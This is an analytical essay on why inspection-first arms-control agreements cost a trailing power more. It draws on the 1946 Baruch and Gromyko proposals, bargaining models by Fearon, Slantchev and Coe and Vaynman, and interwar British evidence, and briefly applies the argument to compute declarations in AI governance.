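# Why Inspection-First Agreements Cost the Weaker Power More: Soviet Refusals in 1946 and 1955 and the Case of AI

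## What does it mean to ask the weaker power to open up first?

Arms-control agreements limit the weapons that rival states hold or could build, and many depend on some way of checking compliance. Under inspection-first sequencing, inspection or disclosure comes before the leading power, or leader, gives up or shares anything. The leader is the state ahead in the technology at issue, and the trailing power, or weaker side, is the rival behind it. Both may accept the same inspectors under the same rules, but while the inspectors work, the leader still has its weapon. The trailing power has a poorer weapon or none, and it has begun to give up the secrecy around its own programme.

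The United States made this kind of offer in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union turned it down.

### The American monopoly and the UN commission

The United States came out of the Second World War as the only state with nuclear weapons, as Summerscales recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), a history in a Los Alamos laboratory journal. In the 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Henry Stimson guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to master production of the weapons. He cared less about the date than about whether the Soviets would by then be cooperative partners, and he warned of "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*,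 a commentary on papers from his archive.

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet side accepted the American draft with one change, which made the commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats this change as more than procedural. Each of the five permanent members had a veto in the Security Council, while the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members leaned towards the United States.

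The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, with a seat for every member of the Security Council and one for Canada. *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, the founding resolution, asked the commission for proposals on four subjects: the exchange of basic scientific information, control of atomic energy to keep it peaceful, the elimination of atomic weapons from national arsenals, and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". It also required the commission to work in separate stages, so that success in each would build the confidence needed for the next. The resolution did not assign the subjects to particular stages, so the American and Soviet governments could both accept inspection and abolition and still quarrel for years over which came first.

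### Baruch's order of steps

The American proposal grew out of a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential scientist. The two groups recommended an international authority that would own or run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry worldwide, from the mines onward. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised several presidents, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added fixed penalties for violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

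*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech to the commission on 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority and a path towards it. The main steps, in order, were as follows.

1. States adopt a charter that defines the Authority's powers and fixes the stages by which control takes effect.
2. The Authority gathers, as "one of its earliest purposes", complete information on world supplies of uranium and thorium, the metals that yield the explosive material of a bomb. It brings those supplies under its control and keeps surveying, and its staff have the right to enter and leave countries to do so.
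3. The Authority takes over the management of plants that make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and it licenses and inspects other atomic work.
4. Once the system is in effective operation, with punishments in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has under the terms of the treaty, and gives the Authority its full knowledge of how to make them.

Baruch left the exact boundaries between stages to the charter, so the proposal was less definite than the list suggests. The United States also promised some early concessions: enough information during the talks for others to judge the plan, more when the Authority came into being, and a gradual transfer of its atomic activities to international control. The letter accompanying the Acheson–Lilienthal committee's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) describes at least four points at which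 the United States would release new information. Accounts of when it would give up its bombs differ slightly. In Baruch's speech, it disposes of them after the control system is working, while Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a stockpile that shrinks in steps, each following a completed stage of control. In both accounts, inspection begins before the United States gives up any bombs, so the plan is a case of inspection-first sequencing.

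The United States had a serious reason for wanting inspection before disarmament. A leading power that disarms before it can detect cheating depends on its rival's word for its safety. Truman, as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes him, refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm against the United States. The country was also sending its soldiers home, and American officials looked to the bomb to offset the Soviet troops in Europe. Baruch argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might do it in twelve months or less. International control would thus spread the means of cheating around the world, and it would be safe only if detection and punishment already worked. The worry had substance, because the Soviet programme was secret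 and drew on information that spies had taken from Los Alamos.

### Gromyko's order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) put the ban first. Signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, would forbid their production and storage, and would destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violators. According to the Department of Energy, states would consider measures to ensure strict observance only after that. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

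The draft convention had no provision for inspection, but Gromyko paired it with a plan of work for the commission, which the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), summarised in a cable home the same evening. One committee would consider the exchange of scientific information, including the "sources and locations of raw materials". A second would look at ways to police production, organise control and apply sanctions. The inclusion of raw materials suggests that Moscow was willing to discuss its uranium, although offering to discuss an exchange of information falls well short of letting surveyors in.

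Soviet diplomats argued that a ban should come before control, on grounds of fairness and purpose. According to Atomic Archive, they complained that no negotiation could be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others into accepting its plan. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko was still arguing that states must know the purpose of control before they control anything, and that the purpose could only be a ban. He said control without a ban would be "meaningless and futile".

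The fear of being exposed while the leader keeps its weapon appears in neither argument. It is an inference from the Soviet position in 1946 and needs evidence of its own. The inference is easy to follow, though, and some Americans drew a similar one at the time. In a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace listed the continued production of bombs, the new long-range bombers and the search for air bases across half the globe, and asked how Americans would feel if Russia had all these and they did not (Wallace, 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*). Under the sequence Baruch proposed, Soviet territory would have been open to foreign surveyors while that force remained in American hands.

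Gromyko's sequence had a matching defect, because it asked the United States to destroy its only atomic weapons within three months and, in the meantime, to rely on other governments' criminal law. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured the basic issue, inspection. At the end of July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

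So the order each side proposed placed the period of greatest danger on the other. Wallace thought a treaty should fix the sequence of events for both sides in advance, and he called this the most important single question. Neither delegation moved towards such a treaty. At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet veto power in the Security Council blocked further progress, and the plan was dead by early 1947.

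### What inspection can take from the weaker side

An inspector who comes to check a promise also learns about the state that made it. A trailing power risks revealing its weakness, the location of its assets, and its methods.

A weaker state that opens up first shows its rival how far behind it is. A state's uranium supply limits how many bombs it can build and how soon, so a complete survey of that supply would also let others estimate its future arsenal. Baruch wanted the results "known to us all", so the United States would have seen the Soviet figures. The leading state has more reason for caution while it is unsure of its rival's progress. If it learns that the rival is further behind than it feared, it can bargain harder or wait.

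Inspection would have revealed where the mines and plants were, because surveyors have to visit a mine to certify it and the Authority's managers would have had to work inside the plants. A register of these sites would also serve as a list of targets for a power with atomic bombs and aircraft to carry them. The register would be far less alarming if the leader had already given up those weapons, which is why the order of steps matters so much.

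Method means how the state does more with less. A country short of good ore may learn to use poor ore, or find a process that wastes less of it. Inspectors in the plant might recognise the method, and the stronger power could then copy it with larger resources or try to block it. A government may also have methods it would rather not admit to, such as the Soviet use of stolen American designs.

The leader has secrets of each kind too. In 1946 the United States was the only state that could carry out an atomic attack, so revealing the locations of its plants was less dangerous for it than for the Soviet Union. But knowledge of how to make a bomb was worth more to a country without one than any Soviet technique was likely to be worth to the Americans, and Baruch's sequence withheld the full details until the end. An agreement that began with an exchange of methods would have hurt the leader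 more. Whether opening up hurts the weaker side more therefore depends on what is disclosed and in what order.

The weaker power also risks more if an inspection-first agreement collapses halfway, because the leader still has its weapon and keeps whatever the inspectors reported. The trailing power can move some equipment and change some plans, but its rival will still know how little uranium it had. Under Gromyko's sequence, with disarmament first, a collapse would have hurt the United States instead. It would have had no bombs left, though its knowledge of how to build them would have given it some protection.

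### The same order of steps in AI

Proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the problem again, with the United States as the leader and China as the trailing power. Several of them start from compute declarations, in which a state or company reports its AI chips, their location or their use. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A declaration could reveal all three kinds of secret at once. The number of chips shows how far behind a country is, the addresses show where its data centres are, and comparing the chips with the models trained on them hints at how efficiently its engineers work. Summerscales draws a parallel between the Baruch Plan and AI, and quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" The parallel is loose, because the Soviet Union had no bomb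 in 1946, whereas China already builds capable models, and a data centre has civilian uses that a bomb plant lacks.

### Does the cost fall harder on the weaker side, and does secrecy help it?

How much secrecy the weaker power loses by accepting inspection depends partly on what the leader already knows. If the leader's satellites, intercepts or spies have found the mines or data centres, an inspection reveals little that was still secret. How much the weaker power gains from concealment depends on how the leader behaves when it cannot see. The leader may hold back out of caution, which gives the weaker power more time, or it may assume the worst and build faster, which leaves the weaker power in a harder race.

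A refusal settles neither question, because states turn inspectors away for many reasons. Stalin wanted his own bomb and his diplomats would not give up the veto, and either reason could explain the Soviet refusal in 1946 even if he had not feared a survey.

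## What can a weaker state gain by hiding how weak it is?

### Why states miss bargains that both would prefer

A weak state gains from hiding its weakness only if its rival would treat it worse after learning the truth. Political scientists usually study this as bargaining under the threat of war, and much of their work builds on James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Fearon starts from the observation that war is wasteful, so both governments would do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the fighting would lead to. In his illustration, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split, or fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each at least $31. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range. He proves that it always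 exists if the states can divide what they dispute and neither likes to gamble, so he has to explain why governments sometimes fail to agree on a split within it.

One of Fearon's explanations is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Suppose each player feels certain of winning and so values the fight at $80. No split of $100 can then satisfy both. Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same facts would reach the same estimate, so they must disagree because one has facts the other lacks. They could recover the bargaining range by sharing those facts, but each has a reason to mislead the other to get better terms. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or conceal it so that an enemy does not prepare.

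Governments know this about each other and discount what they hear. In Fearon's model, a state can make an announcement before its rival makes a demand. If the announcement carries no penalty or risk, the rival makes the same demand regardless. But *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) finds that such announcements can be informative when two states dispute two issues at once. When words are not enough, a state can show strength by doing something that a weaker one would find too costly or risky, such as mobilising its army. It can also let inspectors in, so that its rival need not take its word.

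### A worked example

Suppose a leader and its rival dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. As in Fearon's simplest model, the leader proposes a division and the rival either accepts it or fights.

The leader beats a weak rival with probability 0.8. War gives the weak rival a 0.2 chance of 100, minus a cost of 10, so it is worth 10 and the rival accepts any offer of 10 or more. A strong rival has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 to it and it accepts 40 or more. A leader that knew its rival's strength would offer exactly 10 to a weak rival or 40 to a strong one, and no war would happen.

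Now suppose that the leader does not know whether its rival is strong or weak, and thinks the rival is strong with probability *q*. Either kind of rival accepts an offer of 40, which leaves the leader 60 for certain. If the leader offers 10, a weak rival accepts and the leader keeps 90, but a strong rival fights, and that war is worth only 40 to the leader. The expected value of offering 10 is therefore 90(1 − *q*) + 40*q*, or 90 − 50*q*, which equals 60 when *q* is 0.6. So the leader offers 40 if it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to be strong, and otherwise it offers 10.

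| Leader's estimate that the rival is strong | Rival's actual strength | Rival gets without inspection | Rival gets with inspection | Leader gets without inspection | Leader gets with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | Weak | 40 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| 60% or more | Strong | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Under 60% | Weak | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Under 60% | Strong | 40 (war) | 40 | 40 (war) | 60 |

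When the leader thinks it probably faces a strong rival, a weak rival gains 30 by hiding. That 30 comes entirely from the leader, and an accurate inspection would return it. When the leader thinks it probably faces a weak rival, a weak rival gets 10 whether it hides or not. But a strong rival would fight rather than accept an offer of 10, and an inspection would prevent that war, leaving the two sides 20 better off in total. The leader gets all 20, because it makes the offer and needs to give no more than 40. A strong rival ends up with 40 in every case, so it neither gains nor loses from inspection.

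The example also shows why the leader would struggle to get access by offering a concession. Where hiding works, a weak rival would want at least 40 in return for opening up. The leader already keeps 60 without any inspection, so it would gain nothing from this trade. A promise of 40 would also be hard to believe, because the leader could offer only 10 once the inspectors had reported weakness. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war, the commitment problem, in which states cannot trust each other to keep a deal that both would like. Inspecting first makes the problem worse for the weaker side, because the leader has not yet made its concession when it reads the inspectors' report.

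The more the leader would lose from war, the less doubt a weak rival needs to create about its strength. If the leader's losses from war were 35 instead of 10, it would offer 40 once it thought there was a 40% chance that its rival was strong. Secrecy therefore protects a weak state better against a leader with a lot to lose.

### What the leader can infer from a refusal

So far the leader has drawn no conclusion from the rival's unwillingness to open up, but economists have a strong argument that it should. Suppose there are many rivals of different strengths, and inspections are accurate and free. The strongest rival opens up so that the leader can tell it apart from the others. The leader then knows that the rivals still refusing are weaker, and it lowers its offer to them. This gives the next strongest rival the same reason to open up, and so on, until only the weakest is left and its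 refusal reveals its weakness. Economists call this unravelling and usually credit it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who studied sellers that know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

In the worked example, if every strong rival opened up, the leader would know that a rival who refused was weak. The leader would then offer 10, and the weak rival would gain nothing by hiding. We can check whether officials reason this way by looking at the Soviet refusal of aerial inspection in 1955.

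But the argument needs strong states that want to open up, and the strong rival in the example gains nothing by doing so. Even a slight drawback to inspection would make it refuse. If every rival refused, strong or weak, the leader would learn nothing from a refusal and would return to its original estimate. If a strong rival could instead bargain for half of what peace saves, it would get 50 after proving its strength, and a slight drawback would not deter it. So unravelling is more likely when the leader lets a strong rival share the gains from openness.

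A refusal can also reveal something about a rival's strength and still protect a weak rival. Suppose the leader starts out 75% sure that its rival is strong, and that every weak rival refuses inspection but only half of the strong ones do. Out of 200 rivals, 150 would be strong and 50 weak, so 75 strong and 50 weak rivals would refuse. A rival that refuses is then strong with probability 60%, which is just enough for the leader to offer 40. If fewer strong rivals refused, the offer would fall to 10. A leader that started out 60% sure would cut its offer if even a few strong rivals accepted inspection.

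### Reasons for a strong state to refuse

How much a weak state gains by hiding its weakness thus depends on how many strong states would also turn inspectors away, and strong states have several reasons to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors may learn facts that would help an attacker. Such facts can matter to strong and weak states alike. Governments also worry, according to Weisiger (2024) in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, that if they look too eager for arms control, the other side will expect concessions in other disputes.

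Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to dare to fight. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, so it had good reason to correct Russia's mistake. But Japan kept quiet about its strength, because the Russians would not have believed a mere claim, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

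A state may even act weak on purpose. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) examines China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American-led United Nations forces had broken the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to advance into the North. China had warned against it, but American officials saw none of the preparations they expected from a country about to fight, and they judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible. In late November the American command thought that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in Korea. China had secretly moved in more than 300,000 troops, camouflaging men and equipment by day, and they shattered the UN offensive. Hiding these troops made it harder to deter the Americans, if that was China's aim.

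Slantchev's explanation depends on what happens if bargaining fails. In his model, one state knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. Its opponent either accepts or fights, and can pay for extra forces before fighting. Slantchev assumes these forces are worth their cost only against a strong enemy. A strong state therefore wants to look strong during the talks, to get better terms, but weak if war comes, to catch its opponent unprepared. In the outcome he concentrates on, a weak state always makes a modest demand. A strong state sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength, and sometimes makes the modest one. The modest demand gets it a worse deal if the opponent accepts, but an easier war if the opponent fights.

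Slantchev finds, counterintuitively, that a strong state feigns weakness less often the better it would do against an unprepared enemy, because the enemy has more to fear from surprise and so arms itself on weaker suspicion.

The Chinese case is open to other readings. Slantchev notes that some scholars think the Chinese threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them. Others think China wanted a war, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. His general point, that a state that sends no costly signal is not necessarily weak, does not depend on Korea. It also applies to refused inspections, since a state that hopes to surprise its enemy will not want inspectors counting its divisions.

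Japan and China were both widely thought weaker than their opponents, but both were hiding strength. So a leader cannot assume that a trailing power is keeping secrets to hide weakness.

### When doubt takes the place of weapons

In the worked example and Slantchev's model, a state is either strong or weak from the start. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the small power can choose to arm, which changes who gains from secrecy. The paper builds on earlier work by the economist Joel Sobel, in which weak countries benefit because an attacker cannot be sure that they are weak. Writers on Saddam Hussein's Iraq had called this "deterrence by doubt".

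In the model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that starts without them. The small power can pay to develop them, though the attempt may fail. It can then admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always attacks, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power seems unarmed. The small power's leader may be normal or, with a small probability, "crazy", meaning more likely to share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell whether the leader is crazy.

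Two patterns of behaviour can be stable. In the first, armed small powers let inspectors in, so a refusal shows that a state is unarmed, and opportunists attack it. This is called unravelling, and it has the bad side effect of making every small power try to arm. In the second, nobody lets inspectors in. Unarmed states refuse to keep opportunists guessing, and armed states refuse because the big power would take a display of weapons as the act of a crazy leader and be more likely to attack. Nobody can then tell from a refusal whether a state is armed. The second pattern is stable only if the big power would rather attack an armed crazy leader than live with one. Otherwise, disclosure is the only stable outcome.

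Under ambiguity, a normal leader of the small power has less reason to arm, because doubt already gives some protection. If weapons are expensive enough, the risk of arming falls so much that the big power is better off without inspections, whichever kind of leader it has. If weapons are cheap, the small power arms almost as often as it would under disclosure, and some opportunistic leaders of the big power would rather know the truth. Ambiguity can also hurt the small power, because some opportunists attack an armed state that they would have left alone had they known it was armed. Baliga and Sjöström also find that a big power that wants information may take a tough line, which amounts to demanding inspections, and that the small power then arms for certain.

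In this model, hiding weakness can help both sides, while in the worked example any gain for the weak rival is a loss for the leader. The difference comes from the choice to arm, and it matters only if doubt reduces arming. Doubt probably did not reduce Soviet arming in 1946, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and was unlikely to accept uncertainty about a Soviet bomb as a substitute for having one.

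A state may also need to keep more than one enemy uncertain of its strength. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, is about a country with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Clear evidence of either would help one of them decide to attack, and in the article's analysis there are conditions under which the country stays ambiguous.

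### What the models leave out

In the worked example, the leader makes its only offer after it learns what the inspectors found. Baruch's plan promised the American concessions in advance. If Washington had kept those promises whatever the surveyors reported, a survey that exposed Soviet weakness would not have left Moscow with a worse deal. The example applies to 1946 only to the extent that the United States could have gone back on its promises after the survey.

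The leader in the example can only make an offer or fight, but a real leader can also build more weapons. Suppose it could spend 20 on forces that gave it at least a 0.8 chance of beating any rival. It could then offer 10 to either kind of rival and keep 70 after paying for the forces, which is better than the 60 it keeps by offering 40. The weak rival's bluff would have left it facing a stronger opponent without winning a concession. Hiding weakness helps only when the leader loses less by conceding than by outbuilding the rival, and a rich leader with a technological head start may well lose less by building.

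The models also treat strength as something a state has or lacks when it bargains, but in 1946 Washington was confident that the Soviet Union had no bomb and unsure how soon it would get one. Fearon shows that a declining state may attack a rising one even if neither has any secrets, because it expects worse terms later. A rival that seemed close to a bomb might then have more to fear than one that seemed far behind, and a survey showing that a rival had little uranium might even make that rival safer.

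All these models assume that leaders revise their estimates sensibly in light of evidence. Fearon doubted that they do so for military strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's firmness in a crisis that their own chances of winning a war were lower, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight. If governments are this slow to update, they may learn little about a rival's strength from its refusal to be inspected. A weak state could then refuse inspection without revealing its weakness, but it would also struggle to convince a leader who already thought it weak that it was strong.

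## Why can the inspections that prove compliance also endanger the inspected state?

Inspection can endanger a state as well as leave it with a worse bargain. In the previous section's worked example, the leader learned only whether its rival was strong or weak. Real inspectors also learn things that would help an enemy in a war, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this danger is the main reason governments so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

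Monitoring that proves a state is complying with an arms agreement may also reveal facts useful against that state. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they use it to explain why rivals do not agree to limit arms, even though arming is wasteful in the way that Fearon said war is. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side look wherever it likes. They attribute the refusal to do so to the trade-off.

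### The two requirements of a deal

Coe and Vaynman model the trade-off with two states, A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. In every period they have something worth 1 to divide, and the period runs as follows.

1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
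3. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm. Each attempt has a small chance of success.
4. If B made an attempt and it failed, A may find out at the start of the next period. A's chance of finding out is lower if B was closed, because A then has only unilateral monitoring (satellites, intercepts and spies), and higher if B was open.

If B, the inspected state, cheats successfully, everyone can see the result, and B can then demand a larger share. Opening up to inspection makes cheating easier to catch, but it also affects how the two states would fare in a conflict. A, the inspecting state, does at least as well against an open B as against a closed one, and B does no better open than closed.

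Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that B stays closed only to avoid giving A an advantage in a fight. B is not trying to hide its arming, since A knows about it.

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. A stops giving the larger share if it catches B cheating. To meet the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B is better off complying. The more tempting it is to cheat, the more likely detection must be. A state that can build a bomb quickly needs closer watching than one that cannot, and a limit of zero bombs needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred, because one secret bomb matters more when there should be none.

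A deal that relies on inspection also has to meet a security requirement. What the inspecting state learns must not improve its prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

One of the three corollaries Coe and Vaynman derive from these requirements is that if unilateral monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, the two states can make a closed deal, in which B admits no inspectors and the trade-off never arises.

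If A cannot verify B's compliance well enough through its own monitoring, B has to allow inspections. If those inspections revealed nothing useful to A in a conflict, the two states could always make a deal that relied on them. Even if B could arm very fast and gain greatly by it, B could open up enough for A to notice any attempt to arm almost at once, so A would be no worse placed to respond than without a deal.

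The remaining corollary covers inspections that help A in a conflict. The transparency requirement then sets a minimum level of openness, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal. A cannot bind itself not to use what it learns, which is another commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

### How much openness is safe: a worked example

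If a payoff in the next period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now, something worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in total, so A and B have 10 to share. The table gives the other values on the same scale.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the next period's payoff | δ | 0.9 |
| Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | λ | 0.1 |
| Cost to B of one attempt | *k* | 0.05 |
| B's value from conflict once newly armed | *n* | 4 |
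| B's value without a deal (here, the same as its value from conflict while closed and not newly armed) | *c* | 3 |
| A's value from conflict while B is closed | – | 6 |
| A's value from conflict once B has opened up | *a* | depends on the inspections |

Conflict with a closed B gives A 6 and B 3, so it destroys 1 of the 10. If B tries to arm, it has a 0.1 chance of gaining 1 in the next period, which is worth 0.09 now. B gives up only 0.05 to make the attempt, so it will try to arm unless a deal stops it.

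With these numbers, unilateral monitoring can support a closed deal if it has at least an 8% chance of catching each attempt. The figure is low because one attempt gains B so little. Suppose, though, that A's satellites and spies would catch only 5% of attempts, so that B has to open up. The security requirement is then

1 + δ*a* − *k* + δ[λ*n* + (1 − λ)*c*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The left side adds what the two states could get by breaking the deal. The 1 is what they divide in the current period, before either can act. The term δ*a* is A's value from attacking an open B in the next period. The remaining terms are B's value from shutting the inspectors out, spending resources on one attempt to arm, and then facing A without a deal. The right side is the total to share, 10. If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

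Putting in the numbers gives 1 + 0.9*a* − 0.05 + 0.9(0.4 + 2.7) ≤ 10, so *a* can be at most 6.96 out of 10. This is because, from the next period on, B can get about 3.04 by shutting the inspectors out and arming. The deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 6.96 for A. If A could get more than that by attacking an open B, it would rather attack than keep the deal.

Suppose inspections good enough to catch 8% of attempts to arm would raise the value of conflict to A from 6 to 6.5. A deal is then possible. If the same inspections would raise it to 7.2, B has to keep the inspectors out, even though it would have kept its promise not to arm. A then can't be sure that B isn't arming, and both states lose a deal that would have left them better off.

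### What inspectors see besides the weapons

How quickly A's value rises with access depends partly on the weapon. If the weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, inspectors must visit more places more often. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans. A ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear bombs would take inspectors to a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning that material into bombs would take them to many military bases, because a small team could do the work at any of them and disguise it as tests of ordinary explosives.

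The danger also depends on what secrets lie near the inspected item. Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" if a state keeps them beside the thing it has agreed to limit, as in Iraq, where the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors then pick up collateral information, which is anything they learn beyond whether the state is keeping the agreement. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used the term in a 1951 estimate of what a census of armed forces would reveal, listing economic conditions, the quality of weapons, standards of training and the upkeep of equipment as "collateral" information that each side was bound to gain.

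Closed societies have more to lose from what inspectors happen to see. In a country with a free press and privately owned factories, foreigners already know much of what an inspector would notice, and the factories have little to do with national defence. Where the government controls the press and the army runs the plants, the same visit might reveal the state of the economy, corruption or discontent among officers. A closed society is also harder to monitor without its cooperation, so a rival will ask for more inspection of the states for which inspection is most dangerous.

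### Is it weakness or closedness that makes inspection costly?

The security requirement does not depend on which side is ahead. Suppose A is now the weaker state, with a value from conflict of 3 while B is closed, and B's value is 6, or 7 once newly armed. The same calculation gives a maximum of 3.96 for A, so openness can add about 0.96 to A's value, the same as before. The room for openness is roughly the cost of conflict, which is 1, so a higher cost leaves more room for inspection, whichever side is weaker.

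The model does not show that inspection always harms the weaker side more. Inspection might still add more to A's value when B is weak. A survey in 1946, for example, would have given Washington a target list, and a rival with only a few important sites also loses more when it reveals them. But Coe and Vaynman take the amount that inspection adds as given, so this claim needs support from elsewhere.

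The model also leaves out the loss described in the previous section. A and B both know from the start how each would do in a conflict, so inspections cannot reveal to A that B is weak. A real trailing power might lose in two ways, because the leader could offer it less and could also fight it more effectively. A strong state that opened up would face only the military loss. This argument implies that inspection harms the weaker side more, but it rests on two models with different assumptions.

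In its 1951 estimate, the CIA expected the United States to gain more of the collateral information from inspections, because Soviet society was so closed. On atomic research, however, it judged that detailed inspection would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily", because the Soviets could find out little about that work by other means. The United States would therefore have lost most in atomic research, where it was ahead, while the Soviet Union would have lost most by revealing the kind of ordinary facts about national life that Americans published freely.

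The United States was also less willing to open up than its public proposals suggested. In 1964 it proposed a freeze on missile and bomber numbers with extensive inspections, while its own officials concluded that admitting inspectors to some of the plants involved would not be in the American interest. It sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. In Coe and Vaynman's model, when both sides can arm and inspect each other, a severe enough trade-off between proving compliance and staying secure for either side prevents an open deal.

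The model also leaves out the order of steps, because A keeps its weapons throughout. If A gave some of them up first, B could probably open up further in safety. Soviet diplomats made a similar argument in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations. They said that inspectors needed access, but that while disarmament was incomplete, the inspected state feared the other side might use what they saw against it. They proposed disarming in stages and increasing inspection as disarmament progressed.

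This argument was convenient for a government that wanted less inspection, so it is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. But American analysts reached a similar view in private. In a secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they wrote that the Soviets' main worry was that access to their territory could reveal targets for a strike on Soviet forces. They also gave a reason unrelated to weakness, which was that Soviet leaders objected on principle to having an authority on their soil that they did not control.

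### Britain's bare cupboard

Coe and Vaynman also test the model on the period between the world wars, when the powers involved were not superpowers and not all of them were closed. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. France agreed that no country could lay a keel without the world knowing. The treaties held back naval spending until the mid-1930s.

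The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that built airliners could soon build bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so spies could not tell who was keeping a promise. Inspection could have helped, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919 and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections in any new agreement, but Britain resisted them.

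British Cabinet papers from the 1930s show how inspection could expose a state's weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspection might disclose stocks of war material, some of which had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Britain could accept these shortages only as long as other countries did not know about them. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and ministers feared that permanent inspection would show the French that the guarantee was worthless.

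This is good evidence that a government opposed inspection to hide weakness, because officials said so to each other rather than to the public. It fits the model less well, because the danger in the model comes from the inspecting state, and Britain did not fear a French attack. It feared that France would lose confidence in British protection. The case is closer to the bargaining problem in the previous section, except that the state Britain hoped to mislead was a friend. Britain was also a great power that expected to avoid the consequences of its shortage, and it was neither a closed society nor plainly the weaker side.

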